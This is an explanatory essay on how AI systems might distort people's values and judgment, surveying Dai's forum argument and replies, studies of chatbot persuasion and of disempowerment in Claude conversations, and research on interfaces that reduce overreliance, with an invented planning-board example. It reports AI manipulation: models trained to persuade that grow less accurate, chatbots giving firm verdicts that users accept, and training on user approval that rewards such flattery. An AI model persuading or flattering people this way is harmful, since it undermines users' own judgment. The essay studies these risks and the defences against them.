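Dai describes a situation that nothing has prepared us for. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May the player shut it down? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Most people have no reliable intuition about this. Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

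The second kind of danger, irresistible options, gets worse as AI gets better at searching. Suppose one option in 10,000 is a trap, which appeals to a person more than any good option but would leave them worse off, and that neither the person nor whoever is helping them can recognise it. A friend who compares ten options will find a trap about once in a thousand searches. An AI system that compares 50,000 options will find at least one more than 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰), and will recommend a trap because it looks best. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a sincere attempt to find what someone would like most could end up finding what best exploits their weaknesses.

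New technology has always done some of this, as Dai acknowledges. People invented slot machines without AI. The worry is that AI will speed up such inventions more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them.

### Why manipulation may be easier than protection

Dai also considers AI systems that people use to deliberately change other people's values. The attacker seems to have an advantage, because training a system to manipulate people only requires checking whether they have accepted the new value or started to act on it. A system that protects people would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to measure the difference. Someone could avoid manipulation by refusing to talk to anyone, but would then miss conversations that might improve their values.

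People who are sure of their values may find them easier to protect. A man who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI system to block every message that might change his mind. Someone who thinks they may be wrong about morality can't do this, because it would also block good arguments they want to hear.

Shah at first saw this as one example of the wider risk that powerful AI systems with different owners might come into conflict. Dai replied that such systems might be very good at cooperating, but that the terms they agreed on would reflect their relative power, which could favour people with simple values. Shah found this plausible but was not confident either way.

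*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) supports the first half of the asymmetry. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more so. Both methods had a larger effect than tailoring the message to the individual. They worked largely by getting the model to use more information, and where they made it more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

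The same study gives some hope that people can be protected, because the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and a system that protects people could do the same. Many moral arguments depend partly on facts, such as whether fish feel pain or whether a punishment deters crime, and a false claim about deterrence is no harder to check in a moral argument than in a political one. But fact-checking can't settle whether loyalty matters more than honesty, so a persuader could still sway people on that part of an argument.

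The experiments measured opinions on political issues, which may be easier to change than basic values, so they don't show that a chatbot could make a kind person cruel.

### What other researchers replied

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai's post that the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. Shah expected people's quick value judgments to be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but was less sure that explicit reasoning would fail, since it has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures very similar to the ones they were trained on. Shah still agreed that some wrong arguments are probably extremely persuasive.

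Human reasoning has been successful, but much of that success comes from subjects where mistakes show. If engineers reason badly, the bridge falls down. Moral reflection is closer to what Hogarth called a wicked learning environment, since people may act on a bad moral argument for decades and never get a clear sign that it was bad.

Dai suggested a different safeguard, in which intuition and reasoning can check each other. The commenter cousin_it gave the example of someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, but who feels intuitively that this is wrong. In other cases, reasoning corrects intuition. When the two conflict, people at least feel confused and may stop to think.

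How well intuition and reasoning check each other depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses one bad argument in five. If their failures are unrelated, only one bad argument in 25 gets past both. If they always fail together, as they might when an argument flatters the listener, one in five does. A persuader who tries thousands of arguments and keeps those that people accept will end up with the ones that get past both. Dai thought this check often protects people against other people but would probably fail against much more powerful persuasion. He pointed to cults and Nazism as cases where it had already failed.

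Paul Christiano, who was developing a way to train AI systems to do what their users intend, agreed that people behave badly in some situations and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he had a "mild quantitative disagreement" with Dai about how important and tractable different problems were, and he thought his own skills were more useful for the problem he was already working on. Shah added that researchers who make AI safer step by step could leave the corruption of values for later. Dai replied that they should at least acknowledge that somebody would have to solve it.

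Postponing the problem makes sense if AI systems that do what people intend can later help them reflect. It is riskier if people's values change in the meantime, because those who take up the problem will use the changed values to decide whether anything went wrong. Christiano himself warned that a lot of damage could happen before AI systems can take over this kind of work.

### Asking idealised humans

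Dai also proposed avoiding the problem by relying on people whose surroundings protect them. They would be exact computer simulations of human brains, living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world. Nobody there could manipulate them, and they would meet new situations only when they were ready. An AI system could take as its goal whatever they would endorse after reflecting for as long as they needed.

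Nobody can run such a simulation today, so Dai suggested that the system begin by learning from real people to find out what the idealised ones would want. If real people's values later became corrupted, a sufficiently capable system could stop relying on them and work out the answer directly.

Shah's first objection was that people who are in a situation may understand it better than people thinking about it from somewhere safe. His example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique and changed his mind after undergoing it. Hitchens must already have known it was unpleasant, but he learned something from the experience that he had not learned from descriptions. Dai and Christiano answered that idealised people could also choose to have such experiences when they judged it wise. Shah then withdrew the objection.

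Other objections are harder to answer. Idealised people might look after their own interests instead of ours, or suspect that they are in a simulation and behave differently. Another commenter pointed out that idealised people would have the same weaknesses as everyone else, and would do better only because of their surroundings. If the simulation were inaccurate, they might be worse judges than real people.

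The design of the surroundings is therefore crucial, but hidden dependencies make it difficult. The designers would include what they know matters for good reflection, such as time, safety and company, but they could easily leave out something nobody has noticed. For instance, a supportive world might contain no one with a reason to object, and its inhabitants might then talk one another into a more extreme version of what they already believed. "Familiar" is also ambiguous, because a world familiar to a Norwegian teacher would be strange to a Vai farmer. Shah mentioned a similar point from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, that people's preferences are specific to their society.

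Designers could test for this by building several different safe worlds and comparing the conclusions people reached in them. If people in every world reached the same view about the treatment of animals, for example, that view would not depend on the details of one world. It could still depend on something that every world had or lacked, for the reason Rose gave about universal exposures. If the conclusions differed, the designers would have to use their own unidealised values to decide which world was best for reflection.

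### What people ask a chatbot to judge

Dai's argument was about future systems, but millions of people already discuss their values with chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

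A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is scrubland. It might distort their value judgment by pressuring them to rank economic growth above nature when they care more about nature. Or it might distort their action by writing a public comment for them that misstates their position.

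A transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, this means the user hands moral questions over to the chatbot. Regularly asking for verdicts, such as whether one is a good person, counts as moderate, and trusting only the chatbot's ethical guidance counts as severe. Claude models rated the transcripts on a four-level scale, and on a test set more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

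Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The rate for value judgments was lower, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 conversations daily.

The rate also depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who mainly uses a chatbot to discuss their marriage.

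Where the potential for distorted value judgments was at least moderate, users had nearly always asked the chatbot to judge whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot often replied with a firm judgment of somebody's character, such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely pushed back. They seem to have accepted conclusions without needing much argument, whereas Dai pictures a brilliant but mistaken argument.

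Sharma and colleagues also looked for harm that had already happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no cases of distorted value judgments.

This last result is weak evidence that such distortion is rare. The researchers counted a case only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would probably be content with the new ones. Most users with distorted beliefs were content too, but the researchers could recognise those cases because the users had acted on false ideas, such as an imaginary surveillance plot. The researchers had no facts to check values against, so they could detect distorted values only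 after the user had begun to recover.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got more approval than average. They also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the reason is unclear because the people leaving ratings may have changed over that period. A company that trained its chatbot only on users' immediate approval could make it more likely to give moral verdicts.

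Deferring to others about values isn't always harmful, as Sharma and colleagues accept. Children defer to their parents, and many adults ask a priest or an older friend what they should do. A chatbot's blunt verdict may also be right, and could help someone leave a violent partner. The transcripts show how often people hand moral judgments over to a chatbot, but nobody knows how often they would have judged better alone.

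### Telling corruption from progress

Suppose an argument had turned a slave owner into an abolitionist in 1800. His neighbours might have said that someone had corrupted his values, but almost everyone today would call it progress. Someone later replied to Dai that what counts as corruption in one ethical system is improvement in another. We need some way to tell corruption from improvement before we can say that AI is damaging moral reflection.

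Some people doubt that values can be corrupted. One commenter asked Dai how a person's values could be mistaken when those values are the standard for judging mistakes. Dai had no formal answer but thought some values were clearly more arbitrary than others. If a cosmic ray struck someone's brain and left them with a new desire, few people would give that desire the same standing as a value the person had held since childhood and could defend. Dai regarded the answers people give in completely unfamiliar situations as more like the desire caused by the cosmic ray.

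Sharma and colleagues compare a judgment with the person's own deeper values, which they think each person has to discover for themselves. This standard works well for the user who regrets sending a message, but it is less helpful with the slave owner. If he cared deeply about fairness and had never applied it to the people he owned, the argument brought his judgments closer to his values. But if he valued only his family and his property, a chatbot that changed his mind would have disempowered him by this standard.

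Another approach is to ask what caused the change. Shah expects and wants his stated preferences to change as he learns more, so he doesn't count every drift in values as a loss. A person who stops buying cheap eggs after learning how the hens live has changed for a reason anyone can check. Christiano similarly wanted researchers to find out which pressures corrupt people's values. Both ideas offer more guidance on changes that come from new facts than on changes that come from weighing the same facts differently, and many of the hardest moral disagreements are about how to weigh the facts.

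Dai's most ambitious suggestion was to work out what good philosophical reasoning consists of, a problem called metaphilosophy. An AI system that understood this could examine moral questions without depending on people whose values might already be corrupted. Shah was pessimistic, because thousands of years of effort had produced little agreement about what is good. Dai answered that few people had worked on the narrower question of what it means to do philosophy well. That question remains unsolved. Forethought's interview with Dai also covers whether a good future needs philosophers to agree, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

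Researchers can make some progress without settling any of this by testing whether people are responding to an argument or to the skill of whoever presents it. They could have a chatbot argue for a moral view with one group and against it with another. If it persuaded 30 per cent of the undecided people in each group, its success in persuading people would be no evidence for either view. If it persuaded 45 per cent in one group and 15 per cent in the other, the view that persuaded more people might have better arguments, or it might just be more flattering or more familiar.

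The researchers could then tell everyone what they had done, show them the opposing case, and ask again a month later. People who had changed their minds only because they heard one side should move back towards the other group. If the two groups still disagreed after hearing the same arguments, some people's moral beliefs would depend on which side they heard first.

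## How to protect the conditions of good judgment

If the side people hear first can influence what they later believe, it may help them to form their own view before consulting an AI system. Schools, employers and software companies could adopt this and several other measures, some of which have done well in experiments. A tutor that gave hints prevented most of the harm to students' exam results, payment with feedback led people to reject more wrong answers, and a bonus for originality made people's writing more varied. Riva and colleagues suggest five measures for organisations, including a first attempt without AI and regular checks of what staff can do without it, but say all five still need validation.

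### Answering before the AI does

Someone who has written down an answer can see when the AI's answer is different, which gives them a reason to think about both. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske tested this on 130 people in Britain with two puzzles, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, which asks whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. People without AI got 33 per cent right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start, by clicking on ready-made questions, got 49 per cent. Those who answered alone first and could then consult it got 67 per cent.

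The last group's first answers were only 38 per cent correct, so most of their advantage came after they consulted the AI. They also clicked on about twice as many questions as the group that had ChatGPT from the start. ChatGPT's replies were always right, so the experiment shows that answering first led people to make more use of good advice, but not whether they would have resisted bad advice. Each person did only two puzzles, so the 18-point gap between the AI groups is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2 to 34 points.

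*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task closer to a real decision. Its 393 participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in return for an end to lawsuits. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay, which earned points for valid arguments and good use of sources. The table shows average scores.

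| When a chatbot was available | 10 minutes for the task | 30 minutes for the task |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays, though the differences between individual groups could be due to chance. With 10 minutes, people who had to wait for the chatbot did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. Given enough time, people who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it. Several participants who had listed only arguments against the offer added some in its favour after consulting the chatbot.

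The main drawback of making a first attempt before seeing advice is the time it takes, which may be too long in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in emergency medicine, cites evidence that under time pressure, giving advice before a first decision may balance speed and accuracy better. Riva and colleagues recommend a first attempt mainly for people who are still learning, because otherwise it may only slow people down.

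It is also unclear whether the habit of thinking before consulting AI makes people better thinkers in general. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) had 14 statistics students spend a semester thinking alone, then consulting ChatGPT, then reporting what had changed in their thinking. The students got better at statistics, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not improve, and they mostly used ChatGPT to confirm their answers. The study was tiny and had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence.

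### Interfaces that make people pause

Answering first is one cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts people before they accept an answer automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of these with two ordinary designs. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

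When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64 per cent of answers with the ordinary designs and in 48 per cent with the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share of correct answers from 8 to 27 per cent. People without AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so forcing undid slightly less than half of the loss of accuracy.

Across all questions, however, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57 per cent) and the ordinary ones (56 per cent). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, presumably because people also rejected some good advice. If forcing always raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, it would improve overall accuracy only if the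 AI was wrong on more than about a fifth of questions. This rough estimate suggests that routine pauses become harder to justify as AI gets more accurate, unless its remaining mistakes are serious.

People found the forcing designs more complex but liked them only slightly less (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance. More worryingly, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Forcing may also give the most help to the people who need it least, because when the AI was wrong, it clearly improved performance on the whole task, including the choice of replacement, only among people who enjoyed effortful thinking.

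The 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing among the measures with positive effects, but it had produced mixed results in medicine before chatbots. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors, and another in which a checklist improved their diagnoses.

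Explanations have worked less well. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explaining an AI system's recommendation does not by itself reduce overreliance, and can increase it by making people trust the system more. It also notes that researchers have designed most measures against overreliance for decisions with right and wrong answers. Some of these measures would be harder to use for writing, since a 30-second wait is easier to tolerate before a diagnosis than before every sentence of a letter.

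### Prompting for objections

Software can ask people a question that directs their attention to a possible mistake, rather than make them wait. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tried this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

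The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the task more mentally demanding, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds may not have helped and may even have done harm, so a company that added every promising prompt, or kept only the most popular one, could end up with a worse product. However, the questions challenged the AI's plan, and users may be more reluctant to give up a bad idea of their own.

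Teaching can also encourage people to question AI. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop asked a follow-up question after 59 per cent of their vague prompts to the AI, compared with 28 per cent for other students. A workshop takes time only once, rather than interrupting every task as reminders do, but people may forget what they learned.

### Separate opinions and work without AI

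A group can ask its members to write down their opinions before they talk to one another or consult an AI assistant. Their mistakes are then more likely to cancel out, and the group keeps a record of what each person thought. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. It includes experiments in which Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues showed people one another's answers.

Zhi and colleagues' results also support writing down opinions before consulting AI. They counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not supplied. Among people who got the chatbot late, those with 30 minutes had 1.8 more such arguments than those with 10. Among people who had it from the start, the extra time added at most 0.3. Writing down opinions takes only a few minutes, but people may then feel obliged to defend them, so it is probably best to collect them privately.

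Regular work without AI keeps people in practice, and it can reduce output by surprisingly little. The customer-support agents whose output rose by 15 per cent with AI would lose about 1.3 per cent of their total output if they worked without it one day in ten. If an assistant doubled output, the loss would be 5 per cent. The experiments on practice suggest that days without AI would help beginners most, but don't show how many such days a person needs to keep a skill.

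Managers would also learn from those days what their staff can still do alone. Riva and colleagues recommend using this information to monitor the organisation and not to screen individuals. Employees who thought they might lose their jobs over a bad score would have a reason to use AI secretly.

### An invented example: a planning board

Suppose a town has a planning board whose twelve members decide on building applications, and they are all about to start preparing for meetings with the same AI assistant. The town and all the figures in this example are invented. The board could proceed as follows:

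1. It names its judgments. Some are predictions that can be checked later, such as whether a supermarket will bring more traffic than its developer says. Others have no answer key, such as whether new flats are worth the loss of an orchard. The board scores only the predictions. For the rest, it records members' first opinions and reasons, to see whether these become more alike.
2. It picks the features its members rely on. The clerk watches some meetings and notices that members read the files separately and arrive with different worries. They sometimes say they don't know and ask for a site visit, and long practice helps them spot mistakes in drawings.
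3. It takes a baseline without AI. From January to March, each member answers ten yes-or-no questions a month about old cases from other towns, and estimates how many car trips a day each development caused. The clerk knows the outcomes and leaves out any case that the assistant could look up. Members get 70 per cent of the questions right and 15 per cent wrong, and say "I don't know" to the other 15 per cent.
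4. It fixes a stopping rule before anyone uses the assistant. If members with the assistant give wrong answers at least eight percentage points more often than those still waiting, nobody else will get it until the board has changed how members use it.
5. It introduces the assistant in stages. The clerk draws lots, and four members get it in April. Four more are due to get it in July and the last four in October. Everyone continues to answer ten questions a month, and at the end of each stage they answer ten more without AI.

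These are the results at the end of June:

| | Four members with the assistant | Eight members still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73% | 70% |
| "I don't know" | 3% | 15% |
| Wrong | 23% | 15% |
| Spread of traffic estimates (standard deviation) | 60 trips | 150 trips |
| Correct in the final test without AI | 65% | 70% |

Members with the assistant have almost stopped saying "I don't know", and most of the answers they now give instead are wrong. If a wrong answer harms the town as much as a right one helps it, and "I don't know" has no effect, members with the assistant score 50 per 100 answers and the others score 55. If the board looked only at correct answers, it would conclude that the assistant was helping, because members who have it give more of them.

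Their traffic estimates have also become much more alike. This is harmful only if the average estimate has become less accurate, so the clerk compares each group's average with the actual traffic counts.

The gap in wrong answers is just over eight points, so the board postpones the July stage. It asks the four members to write down their own answers before opening the assistant, and measures for another three months.

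Because the board chose the rule in advance, members who like the assistant can't move the threshold after seeing the results. Fixed dates also make a false alarm less likely. If the board checked each month's results separately and stopped the first time they were bad enough to occur by chance only one month in twenty, it would have a 46 per cent chance of stopping within a year even if the assistant did no harm (1 − 0.95¹²).

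### What twelve people can't measure

The board's evidence is still weak. If every answer were independent, luck alone would produce a gap of eight points or more in about one in 45 such comparisons. If the assistant really raised the rate of wrong answers by eight points, the rule would detect it only about half the time. The final test without AI is even less informative because it compares 40 answers with 80, which gives the five-point difference a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

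Suppose the board wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent. The number of independent answers it needs in each condition is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the board an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall (80 per cent power). The middle term reflects how much the answers vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the board wants to detect.

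Four members answering ten questions a month would need almost nine months to give that many answers. But their answers aren't independent, because a question that misleads one member will often mislead another. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, four of them provide only as much information as 2.5 independent answers, and the board would need about 14 months. By then, the company would probably have replaced the model behind the assistant.

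Twenty boards using the same assistant with different cases could collect enough answers within a month. A single board can still notice large changes, such as "I don't know" almost disappearing. For smaller effects, it has to rely on larger studies, such as the one by Zhi and colleagues, who calculated that they needed about 400 people.

### Who pays for friction

Most of these measures require extra time or effort from the user immediately, while much of the benefit comes later and may go to someone else. If a board member spends an evening reading files before opening the assistant, and this leads to a better decision, the people who live next to the building site gain the most.

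Users may not realise what they gain, either. Ghosh and colleagues' participants preferred the less effective questions. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between groups, even though the groups' essays differed.

A company that adds pauses may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let users accept a batch of suggestions at once by default. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, argues that training models on users' immediate reactions favours whatever feels helpful and misses slower effects, such as loss of skill. The paper compares this to recommender systems, which companies first optimised for clicks. Companies later tried to optimise for users' long-term interests, but mostly measured these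 by whether people kept coming back, which people can do even when a product does them no good.

Users are often right to avoid friction, though. If an assistant makes one mistake in 100 answers, a user who has to wait 30 seconds before each answer waits 50 minutes for every mistake they get a chance to catch. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but not for restaurant recommendations. Friction also makes more sense where people know something the AI doesn't. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI.

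Friction could also be limited to the moments or people that need it. *From Consumption to Reflection* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes short reflection steps that appear only when the reasoning seems likely to go wrong. Riva and colleagues suggest requiring an independent judgment only from users whose initial competence is below a set level. Neither proposal has been tested, and the first depends on software that can recognise when a reflection step is needed.

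Hospitals, employers and public bodies have more reason than software companies to accept friction, because they suffer some of the consequences of bad decisions. Riva and colleagues suggest that these organizations set the level of friction by policy for high-stakes conversations, such as staff evaluations, and make someone responsible for checking whether AI is eroding skills. Denton and colleagues warn that overriding what users want may be paternalistic, since people disagree about what is good for them. Employers' incentives are also mixed, because AI saves hours right away, while a shortage of skilled staff may take years to appear.

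Staff can also get around a compulsory wait before every answer by opening another chatbot on their phones. Measures that take a minute, such as writing down a first opinion or answering one question about a plan's assumptions, are therefore more likely to last.
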